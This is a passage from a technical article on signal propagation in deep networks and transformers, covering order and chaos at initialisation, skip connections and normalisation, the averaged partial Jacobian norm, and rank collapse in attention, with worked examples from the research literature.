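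These exponents describe a typical perturbation, but the worst-case perturbation grows more. A wide square matrix of Gaussian weights has a largest singular value of about $2\sigma_w$, twice its root-mean-square stretching. A linear layer with $\sigma_w=0.9$ is therefore ordered, yet it stretches one direction by a factor of about 1.8. The difference per layer is smaller over many layers, because independent layers rarely stretch the same directions. By random matrix theory, the largest singular value of a product of 32 such matrices is about 9.4 times the root-mean-square stretching, if the width is much larger than the depth. That adds 0.07 per layer to the exponent, enough to turn the ordered network's −0.037 positive if tanh layers behave similarly.

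### The depth scale and trainability

How many layers does it take for a network to forget its input? Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the correlation between two inputs approaches its limit exponentially,

$$|c^{\ell} - c^*| \sim e^{-\ell/\xi_c},$$

with a depth scale $\xi_c$. In the ordered phase $\xi_c = -1/\ln\chi_1$, which is 13.5 layers for the ordered network in the table. In the chaotic phase the formula uses the slope of the correlation map at $c^*$ instead. Both slopes approach one at the boundary, so the depth scale goes to infinity from either side.

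A network can be trained only if its output depends on the input and gradients reach the early layers at a usable size. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposed Jacobians, and transposing a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so each layer also multiplies the gradient's squared length by $\chi_1$. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The forward and backward passes use the same weights, but the derivation assumes that their weights are independent. Schoenholz and colleagues still found good agreement with the predicted rates in random networks of 240 layers.

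They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, with $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4. Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about $6\xi_c$, regardless of the dataset, the optimiser or the training time. By this rule, the ordered network in the table would be trainable up to about 80 layers. The theory doesn't explain why the factor is about six.

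Adding dropout helps to identify which of the two requirements limited trainable depth. Dropout switches off random units during training, so two passes of the same input no longer give the same vector, and $c=1$ stops being a fixed point. The depth scale for correlations, $\xi_c$, is then finite at every weight size, but gradients still keep their length near the old boundary. Switching off 1 per cent of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, as predicted from $\xi_c$. So the network had to preserve the relation between inputs as well as keep gradients at the right size.

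### Skip connections

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, extended the calculation to layers of the form $x \to x + \phi(Wx+b)$. The average growth of a squared perturbation becomes

$$1 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q}\,z)^2\big],$$

where $q$ is now the variance of the numbers that enter $\phi$, and the 1 comes from the skip connection. The factor is never below one. However small the weights, a typical perturbation cannot get shorter, and gradients cannot vanish.

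For tanh, the growth factor per layer falls towards one with depth. Each layer adds at most one to the squared length per coordinate, so the stream's squared length grows in proportion to $\ell$. As the inputs to tanh get larger, most of them land where the function is flat. Only units with inputs near zero still respond, and their share falls as $1/\sqrt{q}$, and therefore as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Multiplying factors of the form $1 + k/\sqrt{\ell}$ gives growth of about $e^{2k\sqrt{\ell}}$, a stretched exponential, where $2k = \tfrac43\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_w \approx 1.06\,\sigma_w$. Making the network four times as deep therefore squares the total growth factor, whereas exponential growth would raise it to the fourth power.

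The exponent per layer therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$ for a network of $L$ layers and approaches zero as $L$ grows. The network is marginal by the textbook definition, even though perturbations grow without bound. Yang and Schoenholz describe such networks as hovering over the edge of chaos.

The ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, is an exception. It doesn't flatten at large positive inputs, so a longer stream doesn't reduce the response. In the version with a second weight matrix after $\phi$, of variance $\sigma_v^2/N$, each layer multiplies the squared perturbation by $1+\tfrac12\sigma_v^2\sigma_w^2$. At $\sigma_w^2=1.69$ and $\sigma_v^2=1.5$ this factor is 2.27, which gives an absolute exponent of 0.41 per layer. The stream's squared length grows by the same factor, fast enough that simulations overflowed after around 100 layers. The relative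 exponent is therefore zero, so this network counts as strongly chaotic by the absolute exponent but marginal by the relative one.

In the ReLU network, an infinitesimal perturbation keeps its relative size, but a finite one shrinks. Yang and Schoenholz find that for two inputs a finite distance apart, $1-c$ falls as $1/\ell^2$, so their distance relative to the stream's length falls as $1/\ell$. The relative distance shrinks because some units receive a positive value for one input and a negative value for the other. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so these units transmit only part of the difference.

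Less growth was not always better in their training experiments on MNIST. Among tanh networks, gradient growth predicted which initialisations gave the best test accuracy, and deeper networks needed smaller weights. The best ReLU networks were those that separated inputs the most, just short of numerical overflow, and these also had the greatest gradient growth. In ReLU networks, the gradients with respect to the weights stayed the same size at every layer, because the backpropagated gradient grows towards the input at the same rate as the activations shrink.

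### A power law for pre-normalised blocks

Transformers normalise the residual stream before each sublayer. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021) worked out this case for fully connected networks in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*. A short version of the derivation needs only two constants. Suppose each block computes $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell))$, where each $F_\ell$ has independently drawn random weights, and let $q_\ell$ be the stream's squared length per coordinate.

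Normalisation gives $F_\ell$ an input of the same length at every block, so the update has the same variance $c$ per coordinate however long the stream has become. (From here on $c$ is this variance, no longer a correlation.) The weights have mean zero and are independent of $x_\ell$, so on average the update is at right angles to the stream and the squared lengths add:

$$q_{\ell+1} = q_\ell + c, \qquad q_\ell = q_0 + c\ell.$$

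For a perturbation $\delta$, normalisation divides its length by $\sqrt{q_\ell}$. It also deletes the part of $\delta$ along the stream, but in a wide network that is a negligible share of a random perturbation. $F_\ell$ then multiplies the squared length by some average factor $a$. The block adds the result to $\delta$ itself, and the cross term $2\,\delta^{\top}J_F\,\delta$ averages to zero because the weights have mean zero. One block therefore multiplies the squared perturbation by

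$$1 + \frac{a}{q_0 + c\ell}.$$

The longer the stream, the weaker the response. Taking logarithms and replacing the sum over $L$ blocks by an integral gives

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{a}{q_0+c\ell} \approx \frac{a}{c}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{cL}{q_0}\Big), \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_L\|^2}{\|\delta_0\|^2} \approx \Big(1+\frac{cL}{q_0}\Big)^{a/c}.$$

At large depth, the perturbation's squared length grows as $L^{a/c}$. The stream's squared length grows by the factor $1+cL/q_0$, so the ratio of the two scales as $L^{a/c-1}$. If $a<c$, the perturbation gets longer but shrinks relative to the stream. If $a>c$, it grows by both measures, and if $a=c$, it grows in exact proportion to the stream.

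For example, with $q_0=1$, $c=1$ and $a=\tfrac12$, 32 blocks lengthen the stream by a factor of 5.7 and the perturbation by a factor of 2.5. The absolute exponent is +0.029 per block and the relative one is −0.025. Over 128 blocks, they are +0.010 and −0.009. Both go to zero as the network gets deeper, so one should expect a small measured exponent of either sign from a random pre-normalised network.

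For blocks that compute $W\phi(\mathrm{norm}(x))+b$, the recurrences of Doshi and colleagues give

$$a = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2], \qquad c = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2] + \sigma_b^2.$$

Without biases, $a/c$ is 1.18 for tanh and exactly 1 for ReLU, regardless of the size of the weights. Biases add to the length of the stream but don't change under a perturbation, so they lower the ratio.

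Normalising before $F$ greatly slows the shrinking of the perturbation, because the stream keeps getting longer and each update becomes a smaller part of it. If the block normalised the stream after the addition, as the original transformer did, every block would start from $q=1$ and multiply the squared perturbation by $(1+a)/(1+c)$. With the constants from the example, this factor is 0.75, and the perturbation's length would shrink to 1 per cent of its initial value over 32 blocks.

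The whole derivation depends on the assumption that each block's weights are independent of the stream and the perturbation that reach it. This independence makes the updates add at right angles, so the cross term vanishes.

### The averaged partial Jacobian norm

To make this kind of calculation testable, Doshi and colleagues introduced the APJN. For layers $\ell_0$ and $\ell$ of width $N$, it is

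$$\mathcal{J}^{\ell_0,\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\frac1N \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial h_j^{\ell}}{\partial h_i^{\ell_0}}\Big)^2\Big],$$

the mean squared stretching between the two layers, averaged over random weights $\theta$. Like $\chi_1$, it applies both to perturbations going forward and to gradients going backward. Doshi and colleagues call a network critical if the APJN stays finite or changes as a power of depth, and ordered or chaotic if it falls or rises exponentially.

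In a deep network of identical layers, the APJN between the last two layers is close to the limiting value of the stretch factor, so a single measurement that takes little compute can identify which phase the network is in. For fully connected networks with 50 layers of 500 units, the measured boundary between order and chaos closely followed the infinite-width calculation. Fluctuations grew as the depth approached a quarter of the width, where the infinite-width approximation becomes questionable.

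Their main theorem covers skip connections of variable strength, in which the block adds $\mu x$ instead of $x$. With normalisation before $\phi$, the limiting stretch factor is

$$(1-\mu^2)\,\frac{a}{c} + \mu^2 .$$

For tanh without biases or a skip connection ($\mu=0$), this factor is 1.18, so the squared length of a perturbation grows by a factor of $e$ every 6 layers. At $\mu^2=0.9$, the same growth takes 57 layers. At $\mu=1$, the factor is exactly one for every choice of $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$, and only the power law remains, so the network is critical without any tuning of the weights. Doshi and colleagues tested this on MLP-Mixer, an image model that uses fully connected layers where a transformer would use attention. With 100 blocks and $\mu=1$, it trained well on CIFAR-10 from various initialisations, but with $\mu=0.5$ it trained well only from initialisations close to the boundary.

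Without normalisation, and with a full-strength skip connection and a tanh-like function, the APJN grows as the stretched exponential of the previous subsections. Doshi and colleagues call this case subcritical, meaning that the stretch factor approaches one from above, but so slowly that the APJN outgrows every power of depth. The term is unfortunate because it suggests decay.

### Transformers with and without LayerNorm

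In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) extended the theory to transformers by further assuming that all token vectors have the same length and that every pair has the same inner product. Attention is bidirectional, so each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and at initialisation it is uniform, so every token receives the plain average over all $n$ tokens. The theory also neglects changes in the attention weights, whose effect on the Jacobian is small in wide random networks.

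LayerNorm is the usual normalisation in transformers. With it, the theory reproduces the power law above, with

$$a = \tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2, \qquad c = \tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2 + \sigma_{OV}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{21}$ is the scale of the two MLP weight matrices multiplied together and $\sigma_{OV}$ that of attention's value and output matrices. Attention contributes to $c$ but hardly to $a$. Under LayerNorm, the token vectors of a random transformer converge to a common direction, which survives averaging, so attention lengthens the stream. Independent perturbations at the $n$ tokens mostly cancel in the average. The power $a/c$ is therefore at most one, and such a perturbation shrinks relative to the stream.

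The default weights of a common vision transformer (ViT), which applies the same architecture to image patches, all have a standard deviation of 0.02. This makes $\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2$ twice as large as $\sigma_{OV}^2$, which gives a power of ⅔. The length of the perturbation grows as the cube root of the number of blocks and the length of the stream as the square root, so doubling the depth reduces the perturbation's relative size by about 11 per cent.

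A perturbation that is the same at every token does not cancel. Alekseev's full recurrence has a separate term for this shared part and implies that, once the tokens have aligned, the shared part grows at the same rate as the residual stream. The term starts at order $1/n$ but grows faster than the other terms, and with large attention weights it was no longer negligible in the 128-block models that Alekseev measured.

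Some recent transformers replace LayerNorm with $\tanh(\alpha x)$ (dynamic tanh, or DyT) or $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x)$ (dynamic erf, or Derf), applied to each coordinate separately, with a trainable scale $\alpha$. The error function erf is an S-shaped curve much like tanh. Both functions limit the size of the sublayers' inputs, as LayerNorm does. But LayerNorm divides a squared perturbation by $q$ in every coordinate, whereas an S-shaped function suppresses it in most coordinates and leaves it almost unchanged in those near zero, whose share falls only as $1/\sqrt{q}$. With DyT or Derf, the APJN over $b$ blocks therefore grows as $e^{\sqrt{b/\lambda}}$, and Alekseev, following Doshi and colleagues, calls these transformers subcritical at initialisation.

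For Derf with $\alpha=1$ and the default ViT weights, Alekseev's formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 4, so the squared perturbation grows roughly as $e^{\sqrt{b}/2}$ over $b$ blocks. To leading order, going from 64 to 256 blocks multiplies it by 55, compared with 2.5 under LayerNorm. Larger weights can increase $1/\lambda$ without limit, whereas the exponent of the power law under LayerNorm cannot exceed one. A smaller $\alpha$ slows the growth under Derf.

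Alekseev checked these predictions on vision transformers with random weights. They closely matched measurements on artificial inputs that satisfied the symmetry assumption. Real images from CIFAR-100 violate the assumption, but in a 128-block model the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured APJN in the middle and deep blocks. Agreement was worst for large attention weights and improved with depth, because the tokens' lengths and inner products became more uniform in deeper blocks.

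In training runs on the same images, Derf models converged more slowly as depth increased and failed beyond a certain depth. Smaller values of $\alpha$ raised this limit, but reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1 made training much slower. Models with LayerNorm trained at about the same rate at every depth tested. Each setting had only one run, and most runs stopped after 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the results are enough to identify large instabilities but not to rank fully trained models.

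Language models that generate text fit these assumptions less well than vision transformers because their attention is causal, meaning that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token attends only to itself, so attention passes on its perturbation in full. For this token $a=c$, and the perturbation grows at the same rate as the residual stream. Later tokens average over progressively more tokens, so the theory describes them better.

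### What training can change

This analysis describes a network at initialisation. Training violates the independence assumption from the first step, because the gradient for one block's weights depends on the weights of every other block. The strength of the resulting correlations between blocks has to be measured, but even weak ones could matter because they reintroduce the cross term.

Suppose each block's response to a perturbation is a tenth as long as the perturbation. With random weights, the squared length grows by a factor of 1.01 per block, or 1.37 over 32 blocks. If the response instead has a cosine of 0.5 with the perturbation, the cross term adds $2\times0.1\times0.5=0.1$, and the factor becomes 1.11 per block, or 28 over all 32. With a cosine of −0.5, the factor is 0.91 per block, or 0.05 over all 32. A trained transformer could therefore amplify or suppress perturbations exponentially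 across its blocks, even though the same architecture is critical for any random weights.

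## How attention makes token representations converge

In a random transformer with LayerNorm, the token vectors drift towards a common direction because attention averages them. For each token, attention computes a score for every token it can attend to, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token then receives the weighted average of those tokens' vectors, multiplied by a value matrix that is the same for all tokens. A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages. If three tokens have the values 0, 4 and 10, their three averages are much closer together than the original values, unless the weights differ a lot from token to token.

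The $n$ token vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$. Rank collapse means that $X$ approaches a matrix whose rows are all the same, which has rank one.

### Why the exponent triples at every layer

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens in a network that has only attention, without skip connections or MLPs. Let $r_L$ be the size of what remains of $X$ after $L$ layers once the closest matrix with identical rows has gone. Let $\beta$ bound the size of the weight matrices, $H$ be the number of attention heads per layer, and $d_{qk}$ the width of the queries and keys, the vectors whose inner products give the scores. Then

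$$r_L \le C^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad C = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}.$$

The bound is easier to read as $\sqrt{C}\,r_L \le (\sqrt{C}\,r_0)^{3^L}$. If $\sqrt{C}\,r_0$ is ½, then $\sqrt{C}\,r_L$ is at most ⅛ after one layer, 1/512 after two and about $7\times10^{-9}$ after three. The exponent grows exponentially with depth, so the decay is doubly exponential. If $\sqrt{C}\,r_0$ is above one, the bound gives no information, but in their experiments Dong and colleagues saw collapse far more widely than the bound guarantees.

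The tripling comes from the scores. Write each token as $x_i = \bar x + r_i$, a common vector plus a small difference. The score of token $i$ for token $j$ is then the sum of four terms:

$$x_i^{\top}W x_j = \bar x^{\top}W\bar x + r_i^{\top}W\bar x + \bar x^{\top}W r_j + r_i^{\top}W r_j .$$

Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores doesn't change its softmax weights, so the two terms without $r_j$ drop out. The term $\bar x^{\top}Wr_j$ is the same for every $i$ and gives all tokens the same weights. Only $r_i^{\top}Wr_j$ makes tokens attend differently, and it is quadratic in the differences. These small variations in the weights multiply vectors that differ only by the small amounts $r_j$, so the output differences are cubic in the input differences.

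If the attention weights were fixed in advance, each layer would shrink the differences by a constant factor, so they would decay only exponentially. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard, 2026) makes this comparison and proves the same cubic rate for a variant of attention in which the weights each token receives from the others also add up to one.

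An MLP can slow the collapse. In the bound, adding an MLP multiplies $C$ by the largest factor by which the MLP can stretch a difference. But Dong and colleagues point out that stretching the differences between tokens more also makes the model more sensitive to changes in its input.

Skip connections do more to prevent collapse, because they give each token a path around every attention layer that preserves its differences from other tokens. Dong and colleagues show that, with these connections, infinitely many choices of weights prevent collapse at any depth. This result is weak because setting every value matrix to zero is one such choice, and it leaves open what happens for typical weights.

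### A toy network with a skip connection

A small example settles much of this. Let attention be uniform, so that every token receives the plain average $\bar x$ of all $n$ tokens, and let the value matrix $V$ be a random rotation, which preserves lengths. With a skip connection, each layer computes

$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + V\bar x .$$

Every token receives the same update, so the difference between any two tokens never changes. The average token $\bar x$ becomes $\bar x + V\bar x$. Since $V$ is random, $\bar x$ and $V\bar x$ are at right angles on average, and the squared length of $\bar x$ doubles at every layer.

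Suppose the tokens start with squared length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.10. With many tokens, the common part then contributes 0.1 to the squared length and the differences contribute 0.9. After six layers, the common part has grown to 6.4 while the differences still contribute 0.9, so the cosine similarity has risen to $6.4/(6.4+0.9) \approx 0.88$.

If we add the same perturbation $\delta$ to every token, it becomes $\delta + V\delta$, so its length grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, an absolute exponent of 0.35. The tokens converge within each run while the two runs move apart. By contrast, a perturbation that sums to zero over the tokens doesn't change.

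The toy network exaggerates the growth because it has no normalisation. The table compares it with a version that normalises the tokens before averaging them. The values show how much a perturbation grows in length when it is the same for every token and points in a random direction.

| Layers | Cosine, no normalisation | Growth of shared perturbation | Cosine, pre-normalised | Growth of shared perturbation |
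|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 8 | 0.72 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 64 | 0.89 | 8.5 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 65,536 | 0.97 | 16 |

In both versions, the shared perturbation grows by the same factor as the common part of the tokens. Its growth relative to the stream is therefore the square root of the ratio of the final cosine to the initial cosine. The initial cosine is 0.10 and the final one can't exceed 1, so this growth is at most $\sqrt{1/0.10} \approx 3.2$ at any depth. The version without normalisation is strongly chaotic by the absolute exponent, but both versions are marginal by the relative exponent, because a bounded growth factor averaged over more and more layers gives a rate that tends to zero.

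### Gradients and the strength of the update

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) prove the doubling of the common part in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, under the same assumption of uniform attention. They also show that the queries and keys have gradients of exactly zero during training if collapse is complete, because they affect the output only through the attention weights, and shifting weight between identical tokens changes nothing.

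This matters even when collapse is only partial. For Gaussian tokens with pairwise correlation $\rho$ and a fixed length, the squared derivative of the attention output is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$ for the query weights and to $1+\rho(n-1)$ for the value weights. As $\rho$ goes from 0.10 to 0.88 in a context of $n = 1{,}000$ tokens, the squared query derivative falls by a factor of about 56 and the squared value derivative rises by a factor of about 9. A single step size is then either far too small for the query weights or far too large for the value weights.

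Noci and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is partly why transformers need Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained a German–English translation model with plain gradient descent, and it scored 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 35.4 with Adam. After they removed normalisation, scaled down the updates and adjusted the sharpness of the softmax, the model reached 35.7 with plain gradient descent.

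The scaling multiplies every update by $1/\sqrt L$ in a network of $L$ layers. In the toy network without normalisation, the squared common part then grows by a factor of $1+1/L$ per layer, or about $e$ over the whole stack. The cosine similarity ends at 0.23 instead of approaching one, and a shared perturbation grows by a factor of only 1.65, whether the network has 30 layers or 3,000. Noci and colleagues prove that, without the scaling, the correlation goes to one as depth increases. They also found in simulations that normalising before each sublayer slows this, as in the table.

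*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It finds that dropout is enough to keep the correlation between tokens below one, because it switches off different random units for each token and so keeps creating new differences. Scaling the updates by $1/\sqrt L$ also keeps the correlation below one, even without dropout.

### The angle exponent and the gradient exponent

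An MLP can push tokens apart as well as stretch perturbations. In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) work out how this push competes with attention. They assume that all tokens have the same length and every pair has the same cosine, so these two numbers describe the whole context. They also scale down the skip connection, so that a sublayer with update strength $\alpha$ passes on $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ times the stream instead of all of it. The stream's length then settles at a fixed point.

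For $\alpha^2=\tfrac18$, the tokens collapse onto a line when the MLP weight scale $\sigma_w$ is below about 2. Above that value, they move apart until every pair is at the same angle, forming a regular simplex. In 16-layer random transformers with 256 tokens, the measured lengths and angles closely matched the theory. Tokens that started in two separate groups also became symmetric with depth, which supports the assumption of equal angles.

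The boundary follows from a short calculation near the collapsed state. There attention adds almost the same vector to every token, so an attention sublayer multiplies the squared difference between two tokens by $1-\alpha_A^2$, the part that survives the weakened skip connection. The MLP multiplies it by $1-\alpha_M^2+\alpha_M^2\,a/q$, where $a$ is the MLP's mean squared stretching and $q$ the stream's squared length per coordinate. Collapse is stable if

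$$(1-\alpha_A^2)\Big(1-\alpha_M^2+\alpha_M^2\frac{a}{q}\Big) < 1 .$$

With a two-layer tanh MLP and the values above, the product crosses one when $\sigma_w$ is about 1.85. The inequality also limits attention. At $\sigma_w=2$, the MLP multiplies the squared differences by 1.17, so the tokens stay apart only if $\alpha_A^2$ is below about 0.15.

Cowsik and colleagues describe the two sides of this boundary with an angle exponent, which measures how fast the angles between tokens leave or approach the collapsed state. Their gradient exponent measures how fast backpropagated gradients grow or shrink from layer to layer. In fully connected networks, both exponents change sign at the same boundary between order and chaos, but in transformers they change sign at different boundaries. Transformers therefore have four phases instead of two, because tokens may converge or repel, and in either case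 gradients may vanish or explode.

The toy network shows how this can happen. The differences between tokens determine the angles, but a perturbation that all tokens share can grow while those differences stay constant or shrink. Gradients pass backwards through the same matrices, so they grow too. Of the two exponents, only the gradient exponent measures how perturbations grow over depth. Cowsik and colleagues call a network "chaotic" when its tokens repel each other within one run, but perturbations could still shrink in such a network.

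They then trained transformers from many initialisations and found that the two exponents, computed before training, predict the final test loss well. The loss was lowest where both exponents were zero. This agrees with Schoenholz and colleagues, who found that a network has to preserve the relations between inputs as well as the size of its gradients. Here the inputs are tokens.

However, the sharp boundary appears only when the skip connection is weakened. In a standard transformer, the stream keeps getting longer, and collapse is slow rather than exponential. With the default vision transformer weights from the previous section, the squared difference between nearly aligned tokens grows as depth to the power ⅔, while the stream's squared length grows in proportion to depth. One minus the cosine similarity between the tokens therefore falls as the inverse cube root of depth, so the network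 must be eight times as deep to halve it.

### From averaging everything to copying one token

This convergence assumes that each token spreads its attention widely over the other tokens. If a token instead puts nearly all its weight on one other token, attention copies rather than averages, and the tokens need not converge. The variance of the attention scores, which depends on the query and key weights, determines how widely attention is spread.

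Suppose the scores are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. The weights are proportional to their exponentials, and a sum of exponentials of Gaussian numbers is what physicists study in the Random Energy Model, a simple model of disordered materials. The largest of $n$ scores is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, while the average of the whole sum is $n\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The largest term becomes comparable to the sum when

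$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n} = \ln n + \tfrac12\sigma^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \sigma^2 = 2\ln n .$$

The threshold is a standard deviation of 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 4.8 for 100,000 tokens. Below it, each token's share of the weight goes to zero as the context gets longer, and repeated averaging leads to rank collapse unless the skip connection is strong enough compared with the update. Above it, a few tokens receive most of the weight. This is called entropy collapse, because entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads.

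In entropy collapse, as in rank collapse, the queries and keys receive almost no gradient. The attention weights barely respond to changes in the scores, because the derivative of a weight $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is close to one. Under a common random initialisation, the scores have a standard deviation of about one, so a token effectively averages over $n/e$ tokens, or about 370 out of 1,000. This is much closer to rank collapse than to entropy collapse. Training moves attention towards entropy collapse. Lapenna and colleagues cite earlier work in which the entropy of attention fell during training, sometimes far enough to make training unstable.

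### Longer contexts

Convergence depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of layers. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) studies the $n\times n$ matrix of attention weights at initialisation for $n$ mutually orthogonal tokens. Its largest singular value is close to one, because every row adds up to one, while the second largest shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Because of this spectral gap, a single attention layer with a long context transmits the average of the tokens far more strongly than the differences between them.

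They measure collapse by the stable rank of the matrix of inner products between the output tokens, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank goes to one as the context gets longer, even though the tokens don't become the same. When the matrix of input inner products is the identity, the formulas of Cowsik and colleagues give a cosine of about $e^{-\sigma^2}$ between two output tokens, or 0.37 for $\sigma=1$, at any context length. The average output token is tiny when the input tokens are orthogonal, about as small as each output token's deviation from it. The average dominates the stable rank only because all $n$ tokens share it, while their deviations point in thousands of different directions.

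Real token representations share a common part from the start, so a longer context makes the attention outputs more similar. With a cosine of 0.10 between the inputs, $\sigma=1$ and 1,000 tokens, the same formulas give a cosine of 0.99 between the outputs of one attention layer. Averaging over more tokens removes more of their differences but keeps the common part. The skip connection adds this nearly uniform update to the original representations, so the tokens keep their own differences.

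To remedy this, Nait Saada and colleagues propose subtracting $1/n$ from every attention weight, which removes the plain average. For orthogonal inputs, the stable rank then grows in proportion to the context length.

### Masks, LayerNorm and clusters

Language models restrict which tokens each token can attend to, and this changes how fast the tokens converge. With a causal mask and uniform weights over the allowed tokens, the first token attends only to itself, and the second averages itself with the first. Without a skip connection, the difference between the two halves at every layer. Later tokens also converge to the first token's vector, so a perturbation to the first token ends up at all of them. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) proves that tokens still converge exponentially under masks in general, but that sparse or local masks slow this down.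 For example, if each token attends only to itself and the one before it, nothing from the first token can reach the thousandth in 32 layers.

*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* also confirms that collapse still happens with LayerNorm for some kinds of value matrices. For others, attention with LayerNorm has equilibria of every rank from one to full. This contradicts Dong and colleagues, who argued that LayerNorm plays no role because rescaling can't raise the rank of a matrix. Their argument relies on exact rank, which is the wrong measure, and their formula rescales each coordinate, whereas LayerNorm rescales each token.

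Suppose two tokens each put a weight of 0.8 on themselves and 0.2 on the other. Averaging keeps their common part and multiplies their difference by 0.6. A value matrix that stretches the direction of the difference by 1/0.6 restores it exactly, so the two tokens stay apart indefinitely. If the matrix stretches it more than that, LayerNorm keeps the vectors' lengths from growing without bound. Attention alone can therefore keep tokens apart, but only if the value matrix amplifies their differences, and the same matrix also amplifies perturbations in those directions.

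Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, look for a guarantee instead of an example. They multiply the skip connection by a strength $\lambda$ and show that, for inputs that start far enough apart, the squared spread of the tokens shrinks by no more than a factor $a$ per layer, provided that

$$a < \Big(\frac{|\lambda|}{|\lambda| + S\,C_M}\Big)^2,$$

where $S$ and $C_M$ are the Frobenius norms of the value and attention matrices. The guarantee is very loose. A rotation of width 4,096 has $S=64$, and $C_M$ is at least one, so an ordinary skip connection with $\lambda=1$ gives $a<1/4{,}225$. The theorem would allow the squared spread to fall by a factor of more than four thousand at every layer.

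Even where complete collapse is certain in the end, it may take longer than the network has layers. Farid compares attention with the Kuramoto model, which physicists use for fireflies, pendulums and other oscillators that fall into step. Put the tokens on a circle at angles $\theta_i$, let attention be uniform and the value matrix be the identity, and reset each token's length after the update. For small updates, only the part of the update along the circle matters, and each token turns at the rate

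$$\dot\theta_i = \frac1n\sum_j \sin(\theta_j-\theta_i),$$

which is the Kuramoto model for identical oscillators. From almost any starting point, they all end up at the same angle.

With softmax attention, tokens first gather into clusters, because weights proportional to $e^{\beta\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)}$ make them attract their neighbours more strongly than distant tokens. Two tight clusters of equal size at right angles attract each other with a relative weight of only $e^{-\beta}$ and take roughly $e^{\beta}/(2\beta)$ units of time to merge. That is about 15 units for $\beta=5$ and about 1,100 for $\beta=10$. If one layer corresponds to one unit, two such clusters with $\beta=10$ would be almost exactly where they started after 32 layers.

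### Do trained models collapse?

Trained models need distinct token vectors to predict a different next token at each position. Training should therefore undo much of the alignment between these vectors at initialisation. Noci and colleagues tracked the angles between token vectors while training translation models and found that deeper models, whose vectors start out more aligned, had more trouble reducing this alignment.

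Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.607 between tokens at layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Synchrony in the Kuramoto model is usually measured by the length of the average of all the unit vectors, where 1 is complete synchrony. With many tokens, this length is the square root of the average cosine, so it would be about 0.78 here. The tokens are far from independent, but after normalisation, about 39 per cent of their squared length lies in their differences from the average vector.

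Kalvakolanu also reports an effective rank of 4.21 for the matrix of token vectors at the same layer. (This is unrelated to the effective rank of a Jacobian.) A single long token can produce a value this low even when the tokens have not converged. For example, if 20 tokens are all at right angles to each other and one is 50 times as long as each of the others, the effective rank is 4.05 by Kalvakolanu's formula, which uses the singular values without squaring them. The cosine is the safer measure, since Li and colleagues found that the first tokens of a context jump in length in a trained model.

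Kalvakolanu replaced the attention weight matrices with approximations of one-eighth their rank. In a random 8-layer transformer, this raised the effective rank of the tokens at the last layer from 17.5 to 39.9. In trained GPT-2, it lowered the effective rank from 4.21 to 3.55 and raised the tokens' cosine similarity from 0.607 to 0.687. Shrinking the value and output matrices by the same amount as a control, without removing any directions, reproduced only about a sixth of the effect in GPT-2. So random attention matrices mostly push tokens together, while trained ones contain weak directions that help keep them apart.

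The evidence is thin, though. Kalvakolanu used a small set of sentences, and a second measurement of the unmodified GPT-2 at the same layer gave an effective rank of 3.16 instead of 4.21. The largest model in the study has 355 million parameters, and current models are orders of magnitude larger.

Skip connections remain necessary after training to keep tokens distinct. Dong and colleagues compared three models before and after training and found that the tokens collapsed quickly whenever only the attention layers were left. Lapenna and colleagues trained transformers on news and image classification and found that the product of the attention matrices across layers still approached rank one. That product describes only the path through attention at every layer. Skip connections add many shorter paths, on which the tokens keep their differences.

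## What attention, MLP, normalisation and skip connection each do to a perturbation

The skip connection carries a perturbation past attention or the MLP unchanged. To follow the perturbation through a trained block, we also need to know how much of it passes through normalisation, how attention or the MLP responds, and how that response combines with the original perturbation.

### Normalisation

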